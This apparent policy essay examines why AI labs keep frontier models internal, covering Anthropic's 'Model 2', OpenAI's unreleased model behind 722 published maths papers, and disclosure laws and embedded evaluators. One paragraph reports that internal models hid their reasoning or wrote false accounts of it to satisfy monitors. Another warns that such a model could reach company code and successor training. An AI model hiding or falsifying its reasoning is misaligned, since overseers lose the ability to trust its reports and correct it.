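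Accounts differ on why Anthropic held back Model 2. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) says that the model had not finished the usual pre-release tests. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Both can be true, since a company has little reason to finish pre-release tests on a model it won't release. Mowshowitz suggests two other possible motives, that the model was too dangerous or that releasing it would have sped up competitors.

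A model like this has no holding period in the ordinary sense. Customers may still get some of its abilities through other models, because Anthropic uses it to make training data and software for them.

By November the debate had moved on to whether companies should keep whole generations of models private. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. Her sources said that internal models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In tests the models had been hard to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning, or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies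 should stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and nobody counted how many employees hold these views. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But there were many sources, at two rival companies, and neither company disputed the main point in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training on one recent model to improve security.

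Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model helps a great deal if the worry is that criminals will use it to break into banks. But if the worry is that the model will deceive its supervisors, heavy internal use may be the worst choice, since it gives the model access to the company's code and to the training of its successor. The July break-ins at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI happened before any release.

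Fear of rivals discourages a company from pausing research, but it is a much weaker argument against withholding models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a company must either slow down and risk falling behind or press on and risk losing control. A company that keeps a model private but continues to use it gives up sales without slowing its research, so it falls behind less than it would with any other cautious option.

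A company that holds back a model might not have to give up many sales. Mills reports the idea that companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A company could sell drug designs or finished software without selling access to the model that made them. If such products earned enough, much of the commercial pressure to release the model would disappear.

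### Credit without release

OpenAI has already sought scientific credit for a model's work without releasing the model. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, reports that the papers fall into 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each family. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The month before, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

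The papers give OpenAI credit for proving the results first. Many of the proofs come with versions that a computer can check, so readers can confirm them without trusting the model or having access to it. The papers also show investors and possible recruits what the company's private model can do. Private models used to be poor advertising because nobody outside the company could judge them.

Rivals learned less from the papers and the material published with them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists that material: ten summaries of the model's reasoning, figures on how many problems it had attempted, and estimates of the computing power used. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. A competitor can conclude that results like these are achievable and don't need a vast amount of computing power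 once the model exists. But it doesn't get the model's weights or the method used to train it. The 722 finished papers also aren't much to train on, since Anthropic's risk report counts distillation as successful only from roughly 10,000 transcripts.

Mathematicians have objected to this arrangement. In September, an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop using private models to attempt hard mathematical problems. It warned that the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". It also asked companies to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

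OpenAI drew on the group's advice about how to publish and gave some of that information. It did not accept the request to stop, saying it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly, but seven weeks later Mills still described the model as unreleased. The wish for credit had led to quick publication of the papers but not to the model's release.

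### What companies have to disclose

Disclosure can mean telling the public that a lead exists, or giving rivals the means to match it. The August risk report did only the first. Readers learned that Model 2 existed, what staff used it for and how it scored, but not how to build it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not have to reveal as much as it did.

AI laws mostly apply when a model is released. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. It defines deployment as making the model available to somebody else, so a model kept private needs no report. But the law does cover internal use in part. Developers must publish a general framework that covers the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and they must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's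 Office of Emergency Services.

The summaries are confidential and, by default, due every three months. As far as outsiders can tell, Astra was private for about four weeks and Mythos Preview for about six. A company could therefore build a model, use it and release it between two summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, but this rule doesn't require them to report a powerful private model that causes no incident.

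The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That boundary is unclear in cases like Model 2. If a private model writes training data for a public one, a regulator and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the private model is essential to the product or is research.

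In a January 2026 paper on internal deployment, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identified three gaps in American and European rules. The rules' scope is ambiguous, so internal systems can escape them. Companies assess a system at one point in time, although internal systems keep changing. Regulators also depend on information that only the companies have. More frequent reports would help with the second gap, but regulators can't ask good questions about a model if they don't know it exists.

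Evaluators who work inside the companies can fill part of that gap. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

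An embedded evaluator who is there every week can notice a new model as soon as staff start using it, which addresses the timing problem much better than a summary every three months. But the companies set up these arrangements themselves and could end them. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, embedded evaluators are the only part of its proposals for slowing AI development that Anthropic will carry out alone. It wants the rest to apply to the whole industry.

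The two kinds of disclosure are hard to separate in the case of the redactions. A benchmark score gives competitors little help, but the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's report might have helped both competitors and the public. Publishing the date on which staff first used a model would let outsiders measure how long companies hold models back and correct their estimates of who is ahead, and it would give rivals almost no help in building one. None of the three laws requires companies to publish that date.
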